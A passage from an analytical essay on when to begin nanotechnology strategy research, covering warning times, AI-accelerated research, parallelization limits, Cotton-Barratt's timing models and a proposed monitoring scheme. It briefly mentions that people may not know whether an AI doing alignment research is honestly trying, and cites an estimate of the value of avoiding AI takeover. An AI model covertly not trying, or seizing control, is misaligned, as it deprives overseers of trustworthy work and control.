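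Overall technological progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so it could be rapid if mathematics and computer science raced ahead while particle physics stood still. But the average doesn't show how fast any particular technology will advance. If building with single atoms is one of the slow fields, nanofactories will be late even if mathematics advances quickly.

Their other reasons apply more directly. With almost unlimited AI thinking available, people could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and combine expert knowledge from many fields. Higher returns would also attract more money for laboratories, and robots could eventually run those laboratories.

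Much of the disagreement is over whether thinking can replace equipment. In one version of their model, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs a weight of 30%, roughly the shares of wages and other costs in research spending. In this version, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. For example, with no new equipment, about 80 times as much thinking would make progress ten times as fast.

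Amdahl's argument about computers gives a very different answer. Suppose 30% of the time needed to develop a technology is spent waiting for experiments, and thinking harder cannot shorten the wait. Even if the rest of the work took no time, development would be only about 3.3 times as fast. The 84 years left until Snodin's median date would shrink to about 25. That is still far sooner than people are planning for, but it leaves time to prepare.

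The truth is probably between the two, since better ideas reduce the number of experiments needed. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin points to protein folding, where AI has greatly improved the prediction of a protein's shape, and says this is particularly relevant to the route to APM that begins with biological molecules. Better prediction saves researchers from making many proteins that would not have worked, but they still have to make and test the ones that might.

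AI could plausibly suggest better molecules for building with a microscope tip and automate error correction, which is partly a software problem. The team in Ottawa would still have to place each atom and check the result. Nobody has yet measured AI speeding up this kind of laboratory work as clearly as METR has measured its effect on AI research. There is a serious possibility that AI will greatly shorten the warning time for nanotechnology, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

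### Leaving the work to future AI

If AI can do research, perhaps it can do strategy research too. Waiting would then be easier to justify, because a late start would no longer mean a shortage of trained researchers.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, made a version of this argument for AI alignment in a 2025 essay. He thinks working out how to build superhuman AI safely might take a huge amount of work, and that people are too slow and too few to do it in time. He therefore argues that they should first aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He considers this no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and probably much easier. Such AI could then help people finish the work much faster than they could alone.

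Nanotechnology strategy looks even easier to hand over to AI, because the people handing it over don't need to have solved anything about nanofactories first. AI would also remove most of the ramp-up time. Training a human specialist takes years, but once one AI system can do the job, people can run thousands of copies.

In the earlier formula, the 52 person-years of parallel work would then take almost no time. The eight years of serial work would remain, but they would shrink if AI worked faster than people. METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, eight years of serial work would take about 19 months.

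AI would also have to complete a long chain of dependent steps. METR's tasks are a reasonable test of this, because METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Eight years of human work is about 16,000 hours, nearly 600 times the longest horizon METR reported in November. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 16,000 hours in a little under three years. If horizons on untidy real work are forty times shorter but grow at the same rate, it will take about a year and a half longer. An extrapolation over nine or more doublings is unreliable, particularly from software to policy. But eight years of human work no longer looks safely beyond what AI could do within the warning time.

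### Trammell's limits on parallel research

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how much a huge number of AI researchers could achieve. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, observes that economists' usual models put no limit on how fast technology can advance, given enough researchers.

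He thinks this cannot be right, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory will not be twice as productive in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. The engineers have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

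Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work and putting the results together. He is mainly interested in whether AI that improves itself would set off an explosion of progress, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If the means of dividing up work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, progress explodes as the usual models predict.
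- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

He does not say which is most likely, because hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI systems the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when the extra systems mostly repeat others' work.

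AI researchers might still have to work in sequence for two reasons. Some steps in an experiment depend on earlier ones, and adding computers allows more experiments at once but doesn't make any of them shorter. Researchers also have to divide the subject sensibly and learn from each other's results. AI systems should be better at this than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but it would not remove the limit on how much work can be done in parallel.

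Copies of the same system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This could be a serious problem for strategy research, which depends heavily on somebody noticing what everyone else has missed. If a thousand copies overlook the same consideration, their agreement will look like strong evidence that it does not matter.

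These limits do not seem to have had much effect so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But this evidence covers one company at the present scale, while Trammell is concerned with what happens when there are far more AI researchers.

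A footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an earlier suggestion of Trammell's that researchers do the most easily divided work first, so each increase in their number helps less than the one before. On this assumption, ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that if this holds and ideas also get harder to find, a century of progress in ten years is no longer clearly the likely result.

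### Work that computers can check and work that they cannot

Recent mathematics is some evidence against Soares's view that deep theory needs long chains of slow steps. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

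People had already done much of the serial work, since the proof came after more than 160 years of mathematics. But many other mathematicians had the same start and did not finish. Although the proof does not show how long a hard question in strategy would take, it suggests that deep theory need not wait for a new generation of researchers.

It also matters that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When a computer can check the work, an AI system can try an idea, find that it fails and try another without waiting for a person to read anything.

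Strategy research mostly lacks a check of this kind. Lean cannot verify a recommendation about who should inspect nanofactories, and it may take decades to find out whether the recommendation was any good. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction within alignment research. He is fairly optimistic about automating the parts that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. For what he calls conceptual research, the main check is people thinking about it, which he considers rather weak. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, and they would find AI work even harder to judge, because they often know that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right but may not know this about an AI.

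METR has tested something close to this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

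Some strategy research is easier to check. Wohlstetter's calculation of how many bombers would survive a surprise attack depended largely on distances, numbers and costs, and a good AI system could probably do a similar calculation quickly. But somebody first had to see that survival was the right thing to calculate. For nanotechnology, AI could probably soon summarise the export laws of forty countries or estimate how fast nanofactories could multiply. It is less clear that AI could tell which consideration should decide policy, or that people would recognise the right answer if it did.

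People's time could then become the main limit. If AI wrote a thousand careful memos, each arguing that a different consideration mattered most, one person reading a memo an hour would need about six months of full-time work to read them all. Another AI system could choose the best ten, but people would have to trust its judgement on the question they could not check.

### What cannot be left until later

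MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superhuman AI that does what people want could solve many problems, but they think that some cannot wait for it. One obvious reason is that a danger may appear before the AI that could deal with it. For example, AI good enough to speed up chemistry might come some years before AI that anyone would trust to advise on arms control.

Other opportunities may close early. Institutions take a long time to change, and the first rules for a new technology tend to become precedents for later ones. Agreements are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will benefit. Two governments that each think the other might build the first nanofactory have a reason to agree on limits for whoever does. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to accept limits.

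These are mainly reasons to act early, and they support early research only where the action depends on it. Few governments would negotiate over nanofactories today, however good the research was. Institutional delay seems the most important of these problems for nanotechnology, because AI could make it worse. The illustrative chain from earlier had six years of research, followed by two years of drafting proposals and trying them out with officials. Suppose there would normally be 14 years of warning. If AI makes both the technology and the research ten times as fast, the warning shrinks to about 17 months and the research to about seven. If the work with officials still takes two years, it will finish more than a year too late.

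Officials can act faster in an emergency, but they still have to follow procedures. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a legal requirement for at least 15 days' public notice may partly explain the delay. They recommend removing such obstacles in advance, including rules that make it needlessly difficult for governments to use advanced AI, so that people can make better use of AI's help when it comes.

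### Planning for a world that AI has transformed

Snodin suspected that nanotechnology strategy research would be "much less useful" if transformative AI came first, though he was not at all confident. He suggested this might be because "everything goes crazy" after such AI, making useful planning hard. The governments and companies that a plan relies on might no longer exist in the same form.

Faster progress in AI therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for starting now. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 80%, rather than Snodin's 2022 figure of 16%. If his other figures stay the same, the chance that nanotechnology follows such AI by 2040 rises from about 3% to 16%. The chance that nanotechnology arrives by then without such AI coming first, which he put at 1–2%, falls to perhaps 0.4%, because that could happen in far fewer futures. Nanotechnology becomes more likely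 overall, but almost all of the increase is in the futures where Snodin expects early plans to be least useful.

On these figures, early research is worth more now than it was in 2022 only if it would keep more than about 9% of its value after such AI arrives. The case for it is much stronger if it would be a fifth as useful in a transformed world as in an ordinary one, but weaker if it would be a twentieth as useful, and "much less useful" could describe either. A detailed inspection scheme that depends on today's agencies and treaties might well fall below 9%. A clear account of why unrestricted nanofactories are so hard to bring back under control could keep rather more of its value, since people, or the AI systems advising them, would still need to understand that before the first factory was built.

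## How can the best time to start be calculated?

Whether a late start can succeed depends on the total time needed to recognise the signs, train people, do the research and get governments to act on it. The simple condition below combines these delays. Its durations are invented for illustration, but it helps show which delays money can shorten.

### A condition for safe waiting

Strategy research can safely wait for warning signs if

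warning time ≥ recognition + ramp-up + (s + p/N) + putting conclusions into practice

Recognition is the time between the first sign and a decision to act on it. The term in brackets is how long the research takes, as given by the earlier formula for serial and parallel work. The last term covers the time needed to pass laws, negotiate treaties and set up inspections.

Suppose there are 15 years of warning. People take two years to accept that the signs are real and three years to build a team. The research needs the same 8 serial years and 52 person-years of parallel work as in the earlier example, and the team has 30 members. Governments then take four years to act:

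2 + 3 + (8 + 1.7) + 4 = 18.7 years

The rules would come into force almost four years too late. Hiring more people cannot fix this, because 300 researchers would still need 17.2 years and no number of researchers could finish in under 17. But if somebody had already done four years of the serial work by the time the signs appeared, the total would be 14.7 years, just inside the limit.

A small standing team could save as much time without doing any research in advance. A few trained people could begin the serial steps at once while recruits learned the subject, so the three years of ramp-up would no longer delay the work. If the team also recognised the signs a year sooner, the total would again be 14.7 years.

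The condition is rather strict because it assumes that each stage ends before the next begins. In practice, officials could act on early conclusions while research continued, and a few good rules adopted on time might help more than a complete set adopted four years late.

On these figures, even a full programme that began today would finish too late for an arrival in 2040. It would skip the two years of recognition but still take 16.7 years, until about 2043.

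### When the warning time is uncertain

Nobody knows how much warning there will be. Suppose there is a 25% chance of 8 years' warning, a 35% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 30. Waiting then has a 60% chance of failing, because 8 and 15 years are both less than the 18.7 required. Someone who planned around the average would think it safe to wait, because the average is 19.25 years.

Doing four years of the serial work early cuts the chance of failure to 25%. Doing three years early would not reduce it, because the remaining work would take 15.7 years, which is still longer than the 15-year warning. This happens only because the example has just three possible warning lengths. If the warning were equally likely to be anything from 5 to 35 years, waiting would fail about 46% of the time, and each year of serial work done early would reduce that by 3.3 percentage points.

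An 8-year warning is much harder to deal with. Even if early researchers had done all the serial work, the other stages would take 10.7 years.

This matters because short warnings and early arrivals tend to occur together. In the earlier example of slow and fast progress, a late programme that had already done four years of serial work would fail only if progress was fast. But fast progress accounted for 82% of the chance of arrival within 20 years, so the early work would help mainly if the technology took more than 20 years to arrive.

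All these percentages assume that the technology arrives and that the early work is still useful when it does. In the example with three warning times, the head start raises the chance of finishing in time by 35 percentage points. If the technology has a 45% chance of being feasible, the middle of the range in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, and the early work has a 20% chance of still being useful, the gain falls to about 3 points. That could still be a good return on a few salaries, but the case for starting early is much weaker than it looks from the 60% alone.

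Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, argues that uncertainty about AI timing is very unlikely to shrink until events are imminent. He suggests planning across the whole range of possible dates instead of waiting. For example, he thinks a new book would take about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving first. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the project's expected value by only a fifth.

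Long delays can also change the usual option value argument that uncertainty gives an investor a reason to wait. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that when an investment takes long enough to complete, greater uncertainty encourages investment up to some point and discourages it beyond that.

### Why extra work is worth less when there is already a lot of it

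The condition for safe waiting assumes that the research takes a known amount of work and is useless until it is finished. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute instead assumed that nobody knows how much work a problem needs.

Suppose that people will solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not before, but they cannot guess that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It might be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 person-years. A simple way to represent this is to give equal chances to 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000, and to spread the chance within each range in the same way. If *a* is the lowest plausible amount, *b* the highest and *x* the total work people do, then

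chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

In this example, every doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points, whether from 10 person-years to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more person-year is the slope of this curve, which is inversely proportional to the total. The twenty-first person-year adds about 0.7 points, while one more after the first 2,000 adds about 0.007.

The rule fails when people know something definite about the difficulty. If the job includes a routine part that takes 1,000 person-years, nobody can succeed with fewer. The rule also fails when many steps must be done in sequence, because a person-year added at the end is then worth less than one at the beginning, but the formula counts them equally.

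Strategy research also rarely has a single solution. Cotton-Barratt later extended the argument from single problems to fields with many problems of different difficulty, which strategy research resembles more closely.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses this rule to compare two kinds of work on AI safety. One would help if roughly human-level AI came within 20 years, and the other if it came in the 50 years after that. People generally thought the early scenario much less likely, and Cotton-Barratt wanted to know whether that was a good enough reason to neglect it.

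In his model of direct value, the value of a little extra work on a scenario is

v = p × n / r

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario and *n* is how relevant present work would be to it, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness. The total amount of relevant work that people will do before the AI arrives is *r*, and dividing by it reflects the 1/x rule. Comparing the two scenarios gives

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

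The last fraction is the other way up because extra work is worth more where there is less of it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at his institute, along with a ratio of past work that he used in another model:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
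| Total work, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the early scenario was therefore worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Most of the advantage came from the early scenario being more neglected, since people would have far less time to work on the problem if AI came soon.

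This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. But Ord had suggested in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour spent building a movement early on might well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Cotton-Barratt's growth model goes to the opposite extreme. It assumes that the work on each scenario grows exponentially from what people have already done, so anyone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher ever after. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever the AI arrives. The early scenario then gains nothing from having less time. What counts is how much people have already done, since a year of work is a larger percentage of a small total:

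0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work on the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early scenario. Cotton-Barratt thought both models were unrealistic and the truth was probably between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude, and that the results weakly favoured more attention to the early scenario.

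Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the figures at face value, and the wide range of the estimates supports his caution. Multiplying all the lowest estimates for the direct-value model gives a ratio of about 0.12, while multiplying all the highest gives 153. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could be enough to reverse the conclusion.

The probability estimate also looks much too low now. A ratio of 0.22 means that, if human-level AI came at some point in the 70 years, there was an 18% chance that it would come by 2035. With even odds, the two models would have given 15 and 3, and both would have favoured the early scenario.

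Snodin's guesses about advanced nanotechnology imply a ratio of about 0.25, close to the one for AI. With a 45% chance of feasibility, they give a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040 and about an 18% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2110. But Snodin also mentions that Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar would take 100 to 300 years to develop. On that estimate, the ratio would be near zero and both models would favour the late scenario. Nobody has collected estimates of the other ratios for nanotechnology.

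### Adding a warning signal

Cotton-Barratt's models compare two uses of effort today, but they don't include warning signs or the option to wait for one. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to wait, because a warning sign could prompt a great deal of work just before the technology arrives.

Suppose people would do 20 person-years of work before an early arrival and 200 before a late one, which is the median ratio of 10. Now add a reliable signal, in either scenario, that gives 30 people six years to work before the arrival. They add 180 person-years, so the totals become 200 and 380, and their ratio falls from 10 to 1.9:

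0.22 × 1.5 × 1.9 = 0.63

The early scenario is no longer the better one to work on now, because other people will deal with it when the signal comes.

If the signal comes four years late in the early scenario, the 30 people have only two years left and add 60 person-years. The early total is then 80, and the result rises to about 1.6, which favours early work again.

A missed signal has an even larger effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody recognises it in the early scenario. The total, *r*, is then equally likely to be 20 or 200. Cotton-Barratt points out that the correct figure to use is the average of 1/*r*, not 1 divided by the average of *r*. The average of 1/20 and 1/200 is 0.0275, which is equivalent to a total of about 36 rather than the average of 110. The result is 3.4, slightly more than with no signal at all. Even a 7% chance of missing the signal is enough to make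 the two kinds of work about equally valuable.

Early work is worth so much here because it matters most in the futures where nobody else does any. This result depends on the 1/x rule, and Cotton-Barratt warns that different returns could substantially change his conclusions. For example, if extra work were worth 1/√x, his original 3.3 would fall to about 1.0, and the figure would be slightly lower with a 50% chance of missing the signal.

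The signal also helps less if newcomers need training. If the 30 people spend three of their six years learning the subject, they add only 90 person-years, and the result with a reliable signal is 0.87 instead of 0.63.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives another reason to lean towards early scenarios. People who plan for an early arrival will have time to change plans if the technology comes late, but people who plan for a late arrival may not be able to speed up if it comes early. Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years and cannot be rushed at the end. Much of the preparation for a late arrival may be of that kind.

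### Models of when to spend

Two models of spending on AI safety address the timing more directly. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, funders do not know when AI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Each decade they decide how much to spend, and they invest the rest. If the median arrival date is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% of the money a year. If the median is ten years away, it is to start spending 5% a year immediately.

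Scaled very roughly to the 84 years until Snodin's median date, this result would mean spending nothing on nanotechnology strategy for about four decades. But the model assumes that money turns into research instantly, with no ramp-up time and no work that has to be done in sequence, and it includes no warning signal. It is close to the best possible case for waiting. Even so, spending starts half a century before the median date, because the technology might come early.

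*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes a "fire alarm", a signal from which funders learn exactly how long they have left. Compared with having no alarm, funders did 36% better when they had six months' notice and could spend a tenth of their money, and 56% better when they had a year's notice and could spend a fifth.

Cook and Corlouer found that an alarm made the best plan spend more in the early years, although one might expect it to make saving more attractive. A likely reason is that they expected money to buy very little research in an emergency. They guessed that doubling the budget would speed up progress by 23% in normal times but by only about 3.5% after the alarm. They also assumed that earlier research would make last-minute research more productive.

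It would be unwise to rely on this result. A month later they added a version with uncertain inputs and commented that its recommended spending would probably be higher without the alarm, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Their formula also raises spending to one power before the alarm and a different power after it, so measuring the money in dollars instead of millions of dollars changes how the two periods compare.

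Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if research gets harder to speed up as it advances, because progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Under this assumption, the best plan involved more early spending than in their standard case. The same was true under the opposite assumption, that research gets easier to divide up, and they had not yet explained the first result. The model has about 40 inputs, and they say they spent as little as five minutes on some of them.

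### Which inputs matter most

In the condition for safe waiting, a year is a year wherever it comes from, so the inputs that matter most are those with the widest plausible ranges. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were, using values from the evidence and examples in earlier sections:

| Input | Value used | Range | Total time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2 years | 0 to 6 years | 16.7 to 22.7 years |
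| Ramp-up | 3 years | 1 to 10 years | 16.7 to 25.7 years |
| Serial work | 8 years | 2 to 25 years | 12.7 to 35.7 years |
| Researchers | 30 | 300 to 3 | 17.2 to 34.3 years |
| Putting into practice | 4 years | 2 to 13 years | 16.7 to 27.7 years |

Serial work has the largest effect on the total and is the only input that can bring it below 15 years by itself. The number of researchers affects the total nearly as much, but funders can avoid the longest totals by hiring a reasonably sized team. Warning time matters about as much as serial work. Waiting is safe with 30 years of warning in every row except those with the longest serial work or only three researchers, but it is not safe in any row with 8 years.

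In Cotton-Barratt's models, estimates of the ratio of total work vary most, from 1.4 to 30. He left out some inputs that he expected to matter less, such as the width of the range of possible difficulty. If that range covers six orders of magnitude in one scenario and three in the other, the answer changes by at most a factor of two.

He also left out how much good success would do in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that avoiding a takeover by AI would be worth 30–50% more if AI automated its own research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it took until 2045. These differences are small compared with the spread in total work, and Forethought admits that it could have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

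Some of the inputs have at least indirect evidence. The growth of AI safety gives an idea of ramp-up time, and the treaty on CFCs gives one example of how long governments take. But nobody has measured the serial depth of strategy research, the likely warning time for advanced nanotechnology, or how often informed people miss a signal. Raising the chance of a missed signal from zero to a half moved the result from 0.63 to 3.4, yet the evidence on that chance consists of a few cases, such as the silence of American physicists in 1940.

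## What is worth doing before there are signs, and how much?

If missing a signal does so much damage, someone should watch for it, and the same few people could do some of the early research. Snodin proposes roughly this in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. He suggests that two or three people should each spend at least half their time on the subject within three years, and that the equivalent of four full-time researchers might work on it within five years. They would develop concepts and plans, monitor progress, and be ready for a much larger effort. Effective altruists had previously given the subject at most half a full-time position.

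The proposal is cheap. According to Rethink Priorities, Snodin's team there spent about $721,000 on 54.5 person-months of research in 2022, or roughly $159,000 per person-year. At that rate, two or three half-time researchers would cost between $160,000 and $240,000 a year, and four full-time ones about $640,000. The Human Genome Project gave a 5% share of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions. The same share of Snodin's guess about spending on building advanced nanotechnology would be $500,000 to $5 million a year.

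### What happened after 2022

Snodin wrote in May 2022, so his two or three people should have been at work by May 2025, but no such team seems to have formed. He had expected to spend about 40% of his time on the subject over five years, but a project offering career advice to professionals took up most of his time from April to September 2022. That November he and Marie Davidsen Buhl released Rethink Priorities' database of articles. Snodin, who now goes by Bruckamp, lists no later posts on nanotechnology on his EA Forum page. He later managed projects at the UK AI Security Institute and worked on METR's time-horizon tests before joining SaferAI.

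Money also became scarce after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of funds for effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. The head of Snodin's team guessed that the movement's funds had fallen to about a quarter of their level at the start of the year. By May 2023 the team was changing its plans, partly because some AI projects had started to look more promising, according to Rethink Priorities' strategy for that year. A reader of the 80,000 Hours profile had suggested Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler worked, as another good place for the research, but the institute closed in 2024.

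Wen (2024) wrote in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, a guide for engineers, that "very few people" were actively working on nanotechnology strategy. She recommended the same three projects that Snodin had proposed two years earlier, which suggests that nobody had done them.

### Snodin's three projects, and a possible fourth

One project is to plan as if advanced nanotechnology were certain to arrive in 2032. Well-informed people would work out what they would do and look for actions they agree on. Some of these might be worth taking now, even if the technology is probably much further off. The rest would become a reserve plan, and the exercise would be good practice.

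When Snodin suggested this, 2032 was ten years away. In the earlier illustration, a full programme takes almost 17 years even if people recognise the signs immediately, so a ten-year plan has to leave a lot out. If hiring takes three years and governments need four, only three years remain for research. The planners would have to pick one or two proposals early and skip most of the mapping of the technology's effects. Deciding what to skip is probably the most useful part of making the plan. But there are very few people to ask, and agreement among three researchers who have read the same forty articles is weak evidence.

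Another project is to choose the technology's most important effects and forecast when they might happen. For each effect, researchers would work out what the machines must be able to do to produce it, then estimate when they might be able to do it. They could extrapolate trends, look at how long similar technologies took, and use their own technical judgement. Separate forecasts make sense because the effects may arrive at different times. For example, Snodin tentatively guesses that more powerful computers would come before the effects on weapons. A better chip might need only a tiny amount of precisely built material, while an arsenal would need tonnes.

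Extrapolating trends will be hard for now. The largest pattern that CBN's team has shown contains 18 carbon atoms, and a cubic micrometre of diamond contains about 176 billion, which is about 33 doublings more. The record would reach that size in about 2059 if it doubled every year, or in about 2037 if it doubled every four months. Nobody yet has enough results to tell which rate is closer, and machines that could build more machines would break the trend.

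The last of Snodin's three projects is to identify and track warning signs. He would begin by listing the most relevant areas of research, the leading groups, the main bottlenecks and the breakthroughs that could remove them.

A fourth project came up in the comments on his post. A sceptic had put the chance of arrival by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, and Snodin replied that it would be valuable to convince him or major funders that this was right, and that he might be very keen to support the attempt. The sceptic had some specific places to start, such as finding out why some of the best tiny bearings studied since 1992 seem to have far more friction than Drexler calculated. This might be the best project of the four, since a convincing negative answer would let everyone stop, and even a partial one would show which of Drexler's claims to take seriously.

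### A monitoring scheme

A usable plan for monitoring progress needs named indicators, a person assigned to check them, a threshold for each, and a response that somebody has already prepared and funded. Otherwise, monitoring can mean no more than reading the news. Without thresholds, people will argue about whether each result is important. Even if they agree that one is, they may still do nothing for a year because no response is ready.

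Several people have suggested indicators of progress. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that Drexler would watch the stiffness of tiny structures, the number of moving parts in tiny machines, and the lattice sizes of the materials used to build intricate systems. Chris Phoenix told GiveWell that before an advanced nanofactory, he expected to see a crude "proto-nanofactory" without its own computer and a general consensus that the technology was possible.

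The longest list of signs to watch for is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). Marblestone, a scientist then at MIT, suggested manufacturing in three dimensions, cheaper and more varied raw materials, larger products and early commercial sales. He also thought any attempt to use impure raw materials would deserve close attention, because it would be very difficult and nobody had any reason to try it yet.

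The list below draws on these suggestions and on recent results. The thresholds are invented, and a chemist would probably change several of them.

| Indicator | Latest position | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of building with single atoms | 18 carbon atoms in the largest pattern (2026) | 1,000 correct steps in a row, with automatic error correction |
| Reusable tools | Each tool molecule makes one transfer (2026) | One tool makes 100 transfers |
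| Independent confirmation | No outside laboratory has repeated CBN's work (2026) | One laboratory does |
| Moving parts | DNA gears and rotors exist (2024) | A device with ten stiff moving parts |
| Protein machines that position molecules | Nobody had shown one (2022) | One builds a chosen structure from 100 molecules |
| Raw materials | Only pure, highly processed ones (2014) | Any serious attempt to use impure ones |
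| Self-copying | No machine makes the parts for another like itself (2026) | One does |
| Money and secrecy | $10–100 million a year, by Snodin's guess (2022) | $500 million a year, or two leading groups stop publishing |

With eight indicators, false alarms would be common. If each one has a 5% chance per year of crossing its threshold for a reason that turns out not to matter, and the indicators are independent, at least one will do so in about 34% of years, and two or more in only about 6%. It therefore makes sense to have a small response to one crossing and a larger response to two. After one, a chemist might spend a week checking the result and write a short opinion. After two in the same year, a funder might release money already set aside for three researchers and ask former researchers to come back. A machine that can make the parts for another like itself would justify the larger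 response on its own.

Checking the list would take perhaps two days every three months, which doesn't justify a dedicated job but is too much to leave to volunteers. In 2022 the head of Snodin's team was advising on Farpoint, a proposed forecasting centre that would give early warning of many kinds of pivotal moments. An organisation like that could maintain the list and pay a specialist for a few days a year. Open Philanthropy's notes include further questions for a periodic review, such as how interested companies and governments have become, and whether it is time to fund research or policy work instead of only watching.

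One sign of progress toward nanotechnology may already have appeared. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed the main obstacle on his preferred route, the difficulty of designing proteins. He has promoted that route since 1981, so he is not a neutral judge, and he says a long chain of developments is still to come. But if someone had put protein design on a list of signs to watch in 2014, with a threshold, a funder would at least have had to ask what the advance meant for nanotechnology.

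A list based on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could also miss the technology. Snodin guesses that if advanced nanotechnology exists in 2040, there is about an 80% chance that it will not look like the elaborate machinery he calls complex APM. The list therefore needs indicators of what machines can do, such as copy themselves, as well as how they work. Patents may be little help. Wen points out that detecting infringement of a nanotechnology patent takes expensive microscopes, which gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret instead.

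### What to do early and what to leave

Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project can help to sort the rest of the work. He places choosing a direction, building skills and growing the field early, and most research on specific risks late. The sooner people discover that they are training the wrong specialists, the fewer of them they train. Skills, like a university degree, are worth more when gained early in a career than near its end. Ord groups making an organisation more efficient, or less likely to collapse, with building skills.

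In nanotechnology, testing Drexler's claims about friction helps researchers choose a direction. A chemist who spends a year learning how weapons inspectors work builds skills she could still use in biosecurity if nanofactories never arrive. Drafting the text of an inspection treaty can wait until there are signs of progress.

The case for growing the field is less clear. Ord warns that a movement may lose its core values or collapse if it grows too fast, and a larger nanotechnology field might also attract people who want to build the machines. For now, a group that can survive losing one member would probably be enough. In 2022 the effective altruists' work depended almost entirely on Snodin, and it seems to have stopped when he moved on.

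Ord allows for early research that tests whether a risk is credible or helps win over academics. He thinks some early research can also help with fundraising and recruitment, because a movement is hard to keep going if its work stays abstract for a long time. He values all of this research for its effect on direction and growth.

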